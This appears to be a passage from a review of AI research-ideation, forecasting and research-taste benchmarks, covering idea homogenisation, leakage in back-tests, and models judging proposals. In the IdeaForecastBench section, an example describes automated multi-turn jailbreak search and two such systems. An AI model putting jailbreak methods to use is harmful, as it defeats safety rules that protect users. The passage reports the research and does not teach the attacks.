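If many researchers use the same few models, a field could become narrower even if each researcher gets better ideas. Bao and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They measured the share of abstracts without any null claim, which averaged 74% in medicine and 77% in social science. The share had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply in both fields, especially in medicine, where AI use is higher. The range of topics in medicine, measured by how far papers lie from the field's average, first grew and then shrank.

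Bao and colleagues attribute these changes to LLMs, but their evidence is mainly the timing. Research on COVID-19 was also declining after 2022, which would affect the spread of topics in medicine. The comparison covers only two fields, and researchers in both used AI. The change in null claims could also come from using models to polish abstracts, which may remove a sentence about a null result without changing the research. In a simulation in the same paper, AI use reduces a field's knowledge, but the simulation assumes that AI use suppresses null results, so it isn't evidence that AI use does so.

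Better causal evidence comes from fiction. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, access to AI raised the creativity ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to each other (cited in Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*). The same could easily happen in research, where many people would be asking a model about the same literature.

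### Agents that choose their own questions

In most of the studies above, a model answers one request with one idea. Agents that work for weeks might find new directions through their own results, as people do. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest attempt at this, which Times Higher Education also covered. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. People set the research topics, budgets and hardware, and the agents did the rest. Most experiments trained or examined small language models.

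Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. They scored the agents' work about two points higher for rigour on a ten-point scale, and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The judges may not have been able to measure the small gap in novelty. In the same project, models judged papers from the text alone in 21 setups, and all 21 failed a basic check with scrambled text.

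The gap was much larger in continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without losing old skills. This was the agents' largest area of research, with 125 core studies. Only 20% of those studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 90% of 166 human papers from major conferences. In addition, 11% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test setup that the agents had built themselves. The comparison favours the humans because major conferences mostly accept papers with something new, while the agents' studies had not passed a similar selection. However, selection alone probably doesn't explain the difference between 20% and 90%.

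Agents will publish null results when the incentives allow it, which many human fields have struggled to achieve. After the organisers gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. But the agents often misinterpreted null results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none.

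In a smaller project, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own research questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as possibly suitable for a workshop but low in novelty and generality. During development, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agent did, so whoever writes those sentences has considerable influence over the questions it chooses.

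Mathematics again provides a counterexample. In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, Wesley (2026) let agents from several model families choose their own approaches to 12 problems from an existing catalogue and two other cases, with no central coordinator. The agents found results that were new to the literature on five problems, including arrangements of 604 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11-dimensional space. They also proved theorems explaining how some of their constructions work. People chose the problems, but the agents' work goes well beyond minor variation on earlier work. It probably helped that the agents could check constructions easily and learn from each failed attempt.

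### Attempts to widen the range

Several obvious remedies have done little, and some have made things worse. Chen and colleagues tested three of them on two models, and counted how many ideas were still about connecting separate lines of work:

| Change | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| More neutral wording in the prompt | 49.7% → 44.9% | 52.2% → 54.5% |
| Summaries of full papers instead of abstracts (1,000 cases) | 45.6% → 55.1% | 48.9% → 52.1% |
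| Longer reasoning before answering | 49.7% → 71.1% | 52.2% → 59.1% |

None of these changes comes close to the 12.1% for human papers. The wording test was mild, because the new prompt still specified "research gaps" across the listed papers. The model also wrote the summaries of full papers, so they may have left out awkward details that could have led to different research directions.

The result for longer reasoning does not necessarily contradict Bao and colleagues, who found a wider range among reasoning models, because the two studies measured different things. Bao and colleagues compared the content of hypotheses about one puzzle, while Chen and colleagues compared the type of idea across thousands of papers. A model could name a different mechanism each time and still always propose combining two lines of work. The studies also used different models, so it is too early to conclude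 that reasoning helps or hurts in general.

Using several models makes the ideas somewhat more varied. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from different models in the same research area were 0.570 apart on average, compared with 0.554 for a single system and 0.599 for human papers. Mixing models therefore closes roughly a third of the gap between a single system and human papers. Mixing agent designs has about the same effect (0.572).

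Personas, prompts that describe a particular scientist, have been tested less than their popularity suggests. Bao and colleagues tried personas and literature search only on models that judged ideas, and the gains were slight. They did not test whether personas make the ideas that models generate more varied.

The most promising results come from tailoring ideas to individual researchers and then penalising overlap between the ideas. In a pilot, Xu and colleagues gave a model short biographies and publication titles for 24 AI researchers and asked for one research direction for each. Two pairs of researchers received near-duplicates, both about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. Handing out different ideas would not solve this, because the ideas also need to suit the people who receive them. A model scored the directions' average fit at 0.77 for their intended researchers and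 0.59 for others in the group.

Their system, DivAlign, therefore builds a detailed profile of each researcher from up to 15 papers, including the tools they have built and the problems their work has left open. It writes several candidate directions per researcher and scores each one for fit. It then assigns one direction at a time, choosing the researcher $r$ and candidate $d$ with the highest value of

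$$A(r,d) - \lambda \max_{d' \in S} \mathrm{sim}(d,d'),$$

where $A$ is the fit, $S$ is the set of directions already assigned, sim is cosine similarity and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a researcher's best candidate has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.70 to a colleague's direction, and the second-best has a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.50. (The numbers are invented.) With $\lambda = 0.2$ the two score 0.66 and 0.68, so the system prefers the second.

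Across 95 AI researchers, the average similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour fell from 0.704 with brief profiles to 0.608 with the full system. Without the penalty, the figure was 0.663, so the penalty accounts for more than half of the drop. Adding it lowered the fit score by only 0.1%. The average similarity between all directions fell less, from 0.331 to 0.294, so the system is better at removing near-duplicates than at spreading ideas across a field.

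DivAlign comes closer than the other systems to treating research ideas as a portfolio, but a model judged the fit, and nobody carried out the ideas. Low similarity among 95 directions doesn't show that any of them is new to the field, or that together they cover its most important problems.

The 936-agent project suggests an easier measure, hiding scores during the first rounds of idea generation, which would take almost no effort. Maier reports that in controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Delphi panels collect private judgements partly to avoid this. Researchers could also request a fixed number of ideas of each type, such as ten measurements, ten null hypotheses and ten replacements for a faulty component. That would guarantee variety in type, but none of these studies tested whether the ideas would be good.

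## Can models anticipate what a field will study next?

On present evidence, models can anticipate what a field will study next only to a limited extent. Models that read a field's recent papers often propose ideas that resemble papers from the next few months, though some of these matches probably occur because the ideas are broadly worded. Models do little better than chance at predicting which research directions will grow. Most of this evidence concerns single ideas or directions in AI research. Only one of the benchmarks below includes ranking a set of options, which is closer to setting an agenda.

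### Back-tests and leakage

It can take years to find out whether a forecast was right, so researchers usually run a back-test. They choose a past date, show a model the literature up to that date, collect its forecasts, and compare them with papers that appeared later. Tang and Yang's count of next-year keywords was a simple back-test.

The main problem is leakage, where the model's training data already contain the outcomes it has to predict. A 2026 model that "forecasts" the research of 2024 may just be reproducing its training data. Later information can also get in through a live web search, which can return pages from after the forecast date, or through old abstracts, which authors sometimes revise without the paper's date changing. Questions written in hindsight may give away part of the answer by using a term that became standard only afterwards.

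A model can have an outcome in its training data without using it in a forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), which studies forecasts about companies, distinguishes the likelihood that the model absorbed an outcome in training, $L$, from how strongly memorised outcomes influence its forecasts, $\gamma$. The contamination of a forecast is proportional to $\gamma L$, so if $\gamma$ is zero, the forecast is not contaminated, however much the model has memorised.

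The simplest precaution is to use a model whose training cutoff comes before the forecast date. *HindSight* did the opposite in its back-test, using literature up to June 2023 and a model with a training cutoff of December 2023. The paper describes the six-month gap as a safety margin, but the model's training data could have included papers from those months, which it was supposed to predict. One of its successful forecasts matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method from August 2023, which falls within that gap.

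Stated cutoffs are not fully reliable either, since developers rarely publish a list of their training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports a sign of leakage in GPT-5.5 at the boundary of its training period. Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to guard against leakage in *ForeSci* by also switching off web search and giving every system a fixed collection of papers from before the forecast date. They then searched all 5,000 answers from two commercial models for names that appeared only later. They found 117 candidates with software, checked them manually, and concluded that none was leakage. This audit would miss an answer that drew on training data about a topic's later growth without naming a specific paper.

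The strongest safeguard is to freeze the forecasts before the outcomes exist, but researchers must then wait for the outcomes. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for a small set of questions in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well agents operate a computer, was 79.6%, and they had models predict when it would reach 83%. The score reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

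### IdeaForecastBench

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents IdeaForecastBench, the most direct back-test of research ideas. The benchmark is built from machine-learning papers and covers 52 topics, such as medical imaging and reinforcement learning, on 12 monthly forecast dates from July 2024 to June 2025. Each topic on each date is one episode, for a total of 624. In each episode, a model receives information from the topic's papers since April 2024 and returns five ranked ideas, each with a problem and an approach. The targets are the topic's papers from about the next four months, 313 on average.

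For each idea, software finds the ten target papers with the most similar text. A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then compares the idea with each paper and gives 0 to 3 points for the problem ($P$), the method ($M$) and specificity ($S$), which is how fully the paper realises what was distinctive about the idea. The paper counts as a match if

$$P + M \ge 5 \quad \text{and} \quad S \ge 2.$$

So the problem and the method both have to be very close, and at most one of them can lose a point. Each paper can earn credit for only one of the five ideas. If $a_i$ is 1 when idea $i$ earns credit and 0 when it does not, then

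$$\text{Hit@5} = \mathbf{1}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{5} a_i > 0\right], \qquad \text{Precision@5} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} a_i.$$

Hit@5 is 1 if at least one of the five ideas came true, and Precision@5 is the share that did. If only the second and fifth ideas came true, Hit@5 is 1 and Precision@5 is 0.4. The benchmark averages both metrics over all 624 episodes.

Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with a forecast about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The forecast, dated October 2024, predicted an automated search for jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation. The search would plan tactics and optimise the wording of each turn. One later paper, on a system called GOAT, described a program that chooses among seven known attacks. It scored 3 for problem, 2 for method and 2 for specificity, so it counted as a match. Another, on AutoDAN-Turbo, described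 a program that discovers its own strategies. It got the same scores for problem and method but only 1 for specificity, so it did not match. These scores came from an earlier version of the evaluation, which used a different model as the judge. Another judge could reasonably have accepted both papers, because they differed by only one point and the forecast's title does not make clear whether the tactics are known in advance.

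Both papers also appeared in October 2024, so most of the research behind them must have preceded the forecast date. A four-month forecast largely tests whether a model can guess what other laboratories are already working on. That is a real skill, but a research agenda covers several years, much longer than the period tested.

### Summaries, breadth and judges

How a model receives the literature made a large difference. In the simplest setup, the model reads up to 20 recent abstracts. In another, it condenses up to 60 recent papers into about eight sentences and forecasts from that summary alone. The second setup raised GPT-4.1's Hit@5 from 0.487 to 0.756.

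The small Qwen2.5 models scored highest, at about 0.95. It is more likely that their forecasts were broader than that a model with 7 billion parameters understood the direction of machine learning much better than GPT-4.1. A forecast such as "Make language models reason more efficiently" will match some paper in almost any month, while one that names the technique, the task and the expected gain can easily fail. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate the breadth of a sample of forecasts from 0 (narrow) to 12 (broad), without seeing later papers or which model wrote each one.

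| Model | Hit@5, recent abstracts | Hit@5, summary | Breadth, recent abstracts | Breadth, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.487 | 0.756 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.571 | 0.949 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.615 | 0.954 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.226 | 0.532 | not rated | not rated |

Of the rated forecasts, 21% of the narrowest group and 41% of the broadest came true. Li and colleagues could not tell how much of Qwen2.5's lead is due to breadth, because the models' forecasts overlap too little in breadth for a fair comparison. GPT-4.1's forecasts were rated much broader when it worked from a summary, so part of the rise from 0.487 to 0.756 may also come from vaguer wording.

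The absolute scores depend heavily on how strict the matching is. Requiring 3 points for specificity instead of 2 cuts Qwen3.5-9B's score with summaries from 0.532 to 0.050. Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4.1 shrinks only from 0.192 to 0.163 under the stricter rule, but breadth could still explain the lead, because a paper can fully realise a broad idea. Using Qwen3.5-9B as the judge raises GPT-4.1's score from 0.756 to 0.822 and lowers some other systems' scores, partly because that judge sometimes returned no usable verdict. In a blind check of an earlier version, people agreed with only 46% of the judge's matches, though they hardly agreed with each other either.

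Leakage is probably not the main explanation for the high scores. GPT-4.1's Hit@5 was 0.744 for periods that its training data might cover and 0.728 for later ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Qwen3.5-9B came out in 2026, after all the target papers had appeared, and still had the lowest scores. A more serious problem is that the benchmark does not compare the models with human forecasters or with a simple baseline that restates five recent papers as forecasts. Since continuations of existing work count as successes, such a baseline might do quite well.

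### Four related benchmarks

Other benchmarks do have baselines, but models often beat them by only a small margin. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 98,000 AI papers to set seven forecasting tasks. *RAP* (research attention prediction; Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which directions within a field are gaining or losing share. *CUSP* (Wu, Lu and colleagues) covers 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines, and *ForeSci* has 500 tasks in four areas of AI.

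| Benchmark | What the model has to predict | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScience | A paper's title and abstract, given the main papers it builds on | GPT-5: 5.64 out of 10 for similarity | One of those papers, picked at random: 4.31 |
| RAP | Whether a direction's share of papers will rise or fall in the next half-year | GPT-6 Sol with search: 52.7% correct | Guessing: 50% |
| CUSP | Whether a specific finding will appear by a given date | GPT-5.4: 49.1% correct | Guessing: 50% |
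| CUSP | Which of four approaches will lead to an advance | GPT-5.4: 79.2% correct | Guessing: 25% |
| ForeSci | Growing directions, bottlenecks, priorities and suitable venues | Best agent on GPT-5.2: 0.648 out of 1 | GPT-5.2 alone: 0.619 |

RAP is the most informative of these for agenda setting because it separates recognising a trend from predicting one. Wu, Liang and colleagues tested 11 models on the same changes, both after they had happened and before. GPT-6 Sol could make up to 20 searches of an archive that contained only papers from before a set date. It was right 72.6% of the time when the change had already happened, but only 52.7% when the change was still to come, which was no better than without search (53.1%). Its forecasts changed from one half-year to the next, but this did not make them more accurate. On questions about which of several directions would gain most, randomly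 reassigning its answers to different dates would have raised its accuracy from 34.7% to 37.3%.

This result is more damaging for the models because leakage should have helped them. GPT-6 Sol scored close to chance even though its training data covered nearly all of the time it had to predict. Its stated training cutoff is April 2026, and the prediction periods ran from January 2024 to June 2026. All five older models that Wu, Liang and colleagues could check on periods entirely after the model's release scored below chance.

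RAP has no human forecasters or statistical baseline, so it doesn't show whether anyone can predict such shifts. Ajith and colleagues found that extending past trends in a straight line gave predictions that correlated at 0.52 with the actual changes across 202 AI topics. Their periods were longer and their topics broader, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but some shifts in research are predictable from simple counts. A funder who wants a trend forecast should probably start with those counts, though even the best of these simple methods explained only 17% of the variation between topics.

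*PreScience* also shows that performance depends heavily on the information a model starts with. GPT-5's similarity score is respectable, but the model had already received the papers that the real authors chose to build on, which reveal much of the direction. In a separate task, systems had to predict which earlier papers a given team would build on, and the best system placed only about 7% of them where a perfect ranking would. When Ajith and colleagues chained such predictions together to simulate a year of AI research, the simulated papers were less diverse than the real ones from that year. They also became less novel over the simulated year because they increasingly resembled earlier simulated papers.

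CUSP's near-chance result on yes-or-no questions is weaker evidence against the models' foresight than it appears. Many of the questions are very narrow. One was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that compounds acting on an opioid receptor in a particular way strengthen pain relief in mice without worse side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly because any finding this specific is unlikely to appear by a given date. The answer was wrong, but the reasoning is sensible for such questions. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its training cutoff, so these questions may not measure foresight very well. Wu, Lu and colleagues note that always answering no would have been right 57% of the time. That comparison may be too harsh, because they adjusted the models' scores for any leaning towards yes or no, and the same adjustment would probably lower the score for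 always answering no to 50%.

The models did much better on multiple-choice questions, but those test whether a model can recognize the right answer. When the models had to propose approaches themselves, GPT-5.4's proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for agreement with what researchers did. All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. Part of this error comes from the test, which includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecast can be years too late but not years too early.

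People scored 73.0% on yes-or-no questions about 100 AI advances, while GPT-4o scored 52.5% with the same background material. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and leakage can also affect people. They took part after many of the advances had happened, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, some may have half-remembered the answers.

### Predicting the rest of a paper

A narrower task is to predict which experiments a research team ran after its first result. In a small informal test, researchers reduced four AI safety papers to their main findings and had seven models propose up to 64 follow-up experiments for each. Together, the models found all eight hidden results for one paper but only two of seven for another. The five they missed involved a training technique that none of the models connected with the main finding, although many of the experiments they proposed instead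 were sensible. Results varied more between papers than between models, so a model's score on such a test depends a lot on the choice of papers.

The original write-up stated that two models had memorised one of the papers. A reader pointed out that one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had come out two months before the paper did. The claim rested on the models' own reports that they recognised the text. These were probably hallucinations, which is a good reason to distrust any leakage check that relies on asking a model whether it recognises a text. In a follow-up check, none of the seven models could name any of that paper's six authors. Several named four of another paper's five authors, most likely because the same group had written a well-known earlier paper. As a better test, the reader suggested giving a model the title and authors, having it recall as much as it can, and comparing the result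 with guesses from a model that could not have seen the paper. Both sides agreed that memorisation had probably not affected the main results.

### Forecasting a field is different from advising it

All of these benchmarks treat what researchers did next as the right answer. This is reasonable for a forecast, but a funder wants to know what researchers should do, which can be very different. As with Tang and Yang's keyword measure, an important question that nobody else takes up scores nothing on IdeaForecastBench, while five fashionable extensions can get a perfect score. *HindSight* acknowledges this "conformity bias" and accepts it as a trade-off. It strengthens the bias by scoring each idea on the citations and venue of the papers it matches.

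For a funder, the popularity of a question can even count against it. As a rough model, the value of funding a question is

$$V(1 - p),$$

where $V$ is the value of the answer and $p$ is the probability that someone else will soon provide it anyway. Take a popular question with $V = 10$ and $p = 0.9$, and a neglected one with $V = 4$ and $p = 0.1$. (The numbers are invented.) Funding the popular question is worth 1, and funding the neglected one is worth 3.6. A perfect forecaster would know $p$ for every question and might know nothing about $V$. Its forecasts would still be useful, mainly as a guide to what the funder can leave to others. The formula leaves out some good reasons to fund popular work, such as getting the answer sooner or checking it independently.

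$V$ and $p$ are partly related, because researchers tend to choose questions that they consider important and feasible. A model with no idea what specialists will do next probably doesn't understand the field well enough to advise it. But researchers also follow grants, data and attention, and a back-test cannot distinguish these motives.

*ForeSci* comes closest to testing advice, since a quarter of its tasks require ranking research options for a team with limited time. In one, an agent based on Qwen3-235B ranked the evaluation of robots and other physical agents last because the tools were immature. Its answer scored 0.89 out of 1 for support from the literature, but only 0.20 for agreement with the reference ranking, which put that option first. Tian and colleagues use this as an example of "pseudo-foresight", a persuasive argument for the wrong conclusion. It may well be, but the reference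 ranking comes largely from what the field did afterwards, and a small team without the tools might have been right to wait.

The general warning holds across their results. Agents made GPT-5.2's answers more persuasive to reviewers (up to 0.748, from 0.688 for the model alone) but improved agreement with later research by less. Adding checks between gathering evidence and making a decision, such as separating a problem's cause from its symptoms, raised agreement by a further 0.03 on average.

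The distinction also limits what the negative results show. A model that cannot predict which directions will gain share in the next six months could still be good at spotting neglected questions, since the two tasks need partly different knowledge. Forecasts of experimental results are more relevant to advice, because they bear on whether a project would work. If many researchers start to follow models' suggestions, back-tests will become harder to interpret, since a forecast can come true because people acted on it.

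A better test of a model's advice would give it an old collection of papers and check whether it picks out questions that few people were studying then but that later proved important. None of these benchmarks does this. Even such a test could include only questions that somebody eventually took up.

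## Can models judge which proposals deserve priority?

Models can choose good experiments when the problem is fixed and software scores the results. Most do no better than chance at predicting which of two research proposals experts would prefer. Models trained on past editorial decisions do considerably better, although they may be learning a field's habits more than the merit of its research. Setting an agenda depends heavily on this kind of selection, but these tests cover only pairs of proposals or small sets of experiments, not whole agendas.

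Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Picking problems matters most for an agenda, but it is the hardest part to test because nobody has a list of right answers. Researchers therefore use proxies such as experts' preferences, benchmark scores or journal prestige, and how informative a result is depends on how good the proxy is.

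### Agreement with AI safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had not covered. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

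The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher from outside the discussion.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, two researchers agreed 53% of the time, which is within the margin of error of the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only researchers who were very confident afterwards. They agreed 68% of the time, but that figure comes from about 60 comparisons.

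The low figure does not mean that experts know nothing. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which equals 0.53 when $q$ is about 0.62. A single expert would be a poor guide, but a majority of 45 such experts would pick the better proposal about 95% of the time. This is the best argument for the large panels in CHNRI exercises. It fails to the extent that experts share the same mistakes, and the true agreement rate could also be lower than 53%.

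The proposals were also unusually hard to tell apart, since one model had written them all and software had already removed the weaker ones. Baig and colleagues had a model classify 129 disagreements from recordings of the discussions. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, which more time would partly fix. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or from different weights on importance, novelty and tractability, and more reading would do little to resolve these.

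### How the filter shapes the benchmark

Labels that other experts reject half the time are useless for testing a model, so Baig and colleagues filtered them. They kept a pair only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs.

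Scores from researchers outside the discussion matched these labels 77% of the time. This figure ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the limit removes. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. The 77% figure may be slightly too high, because Baig and colleagues used the same researchers' scores to check that their filter raised agreement. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

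The 77% therefore applies to pairs that somebody found easy to judge. Funders have the most trouble with proposals near the cut-off, where the differences are small, and the benchmark excludes those cases.

| Model | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Human researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
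| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score within

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx \pm 10 \text{ percentage points}$$

of 50% in 95% of tests. The real uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a proposal. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. So Fable 5's score on its own is weak evidence of any skill. Its score did rise from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which makes pure luck less likely. The order of the other models means very little. Opus 5 went from 51% to 62% when the prompt requested its own judgement instead of a prediction of a particular researcher's.

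People probably do better than Fable 5 on the full benchmark, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Without the four most frequent proposals, 52 pairs remain, and the gap shrinks to 8 points (70% for people, 62% for Fable 5). The human labels also come from researchers who had talked to a colleague, while each model worked alone. Stronger models have come out since, and their scores could be quite different.

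Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. A funder who uses a model to rank responses to a call for proposals could easily get a ranking of how closely the responses follow the call.

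Models may also have useful information that their overall preferences don't reflect. When Baig and colleagues had five models compare the proposals on novelty alone, the answers correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but hardly at all with the models' overall preferences. The models' overall preferences followed their judgments of importance, which barely correlated with the researchers' choices. It might therefore help to collect separate scores for each criterion, as CHNRI exercises do, and let people choose the weights, though nobody has tested this on new pairs.

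People find this kind of selection hard too. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with a different system and entered the two they considered best in a real selection round for a research fellowship, without telling the selectors that a model had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

### A bias towards approval

A model that reviews proposals one at a time, instead of choosing between two, can approve them all. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models come fairly close to doing so. The study used 1,099 submissions to the ICLR conference whose reviewers agreed on whether the methods were sound or weak. A model extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each submission, leaving out the results. Twelve models then judged whether the plan could properly test the hypothesis, first with a standard prompt and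 then with a strict one that told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

| | Standard: sound proposals approved | Standard: weak proposals approved | Strict: sound proposals approved | Strict: weak proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 91.8% | 74.0% | 36.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 66.4% | 27.8% |

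The strict prompt mostly made the models reject more proposals, without making them better at telling sound ones from weak ones. On average, they approved sound proposals 18 percentage points more often than weak ones with the standard prompt, and 16 points more often with the strict one. Given 50 sound and 50 weak proposals, they would approve about 46 sound and 37 weak ones with the standard prompt, and about 18 sound and 10 weak ones with the strict prompt. A funder who can pay for only 15 projects would still have to choose among the approved proposals, many of them weak. Results differed widely between models, however. Opus 4.6 separated the two groups much better with the strict prompt, while GPT-5.4 did well with the standard prompt but rejected everything with the strict one.

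The ICLR reviewers had read complete papers, so some "weak" labels may reflect disappointing results that nobody could have foreseen from the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that the researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, and individual judges often disagree, so some of these apparent model errors are probably errors in the labels.

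### Choosing among their own experiments

Neither benchmark shows whether the preferred proposals would have led to anything. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) tested this on a small scale by having software attempt every experiment the models proposed, including those they ranked last.

Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing, along with their code. Each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies, and proposed five small experiments per paper that could show whether a direction deserves a larger study. For each experiment, the model stated a hypothesis, set a measurable threshold, such as an improvement of five percentage points, and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. The model then ranked the five experiments by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate coding agent had up to 45 minutes on one graphics processor to run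 each experiment.

Every label in the study came from a model. Three models judged whether each experiment was sound and valuable, two checked whether it was new, and three reviewed how obvious it was. Two of the three judges were among the six models being tested. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show that people would have chosen better.

The agents proposed 415 experiments, and the models that judged them considered 194 sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the seed paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. Among the 412 experiments that produced a result, 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all eight runs of the four larger models began with the same experiment. These figures fit Tang and Yang's finding, based on much older models, that models stay close to their seed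 papers.

The agents' rankings added little. An agent's first choice was the experiment that the judges valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent had written down first did almost as well, with the agent's choice only 3 percentage points better (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The first choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

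Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and rank them in roughly that order. Their first choices passed the threshold 47% of the time and their last choices 29%, so their rankings favoured experiments that were likely to succeed. The judges, who saw the results before judging value, also favoured experiments that passed. Part of the 38% may therefore come from a shared bias towards safe experiments. When fresh copies of the six models ranked the same experiments using the paper and the descriptions, they put a surprising experiment first less often than chance would predict. A funder who wants unconventional research has reason to be wary of such rankings.

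### Forecasts and the Brier score

Kanke measured the agents' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability for experiment $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it did not. Suppose an agent gives two experiments an 80% chance each, and only the first one passes. The squared differences are $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$, so the score is 0.34. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

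The agents scored 0.192, where lower is better. Predicting the pass rate from the other six papers for every experiment would have scored 0.240, so the agents' forecasts clearly contained some information about what would work. However, a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments did about as well (the difference was 0.006, well within the margin of error), so the agents' own reading and literature searches gave them no measurable advantage. Averaging the forecasts of all six models improved the score slightly, to 0.179, and takes little extra effort.

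The rankings had no consequences, because the agents knew that every experiment would run. An agent with a real budget might choose more carefully. But a single researcher's five experiments cost only about $15 in total, including the cost of running them, so a laboratory could run them all.

Kanke also cites a review by the evaluation group METR that covered AI agents inside four leading AI companies in early 2026. The review found no evidence that any company relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

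### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

Models seem to do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and the models can learn from each result. *TasteVal* has eight tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate model writes the code. The tested model has 40 hours on one graphics processor to get the highest score it can. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

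Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much computing a model saves. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

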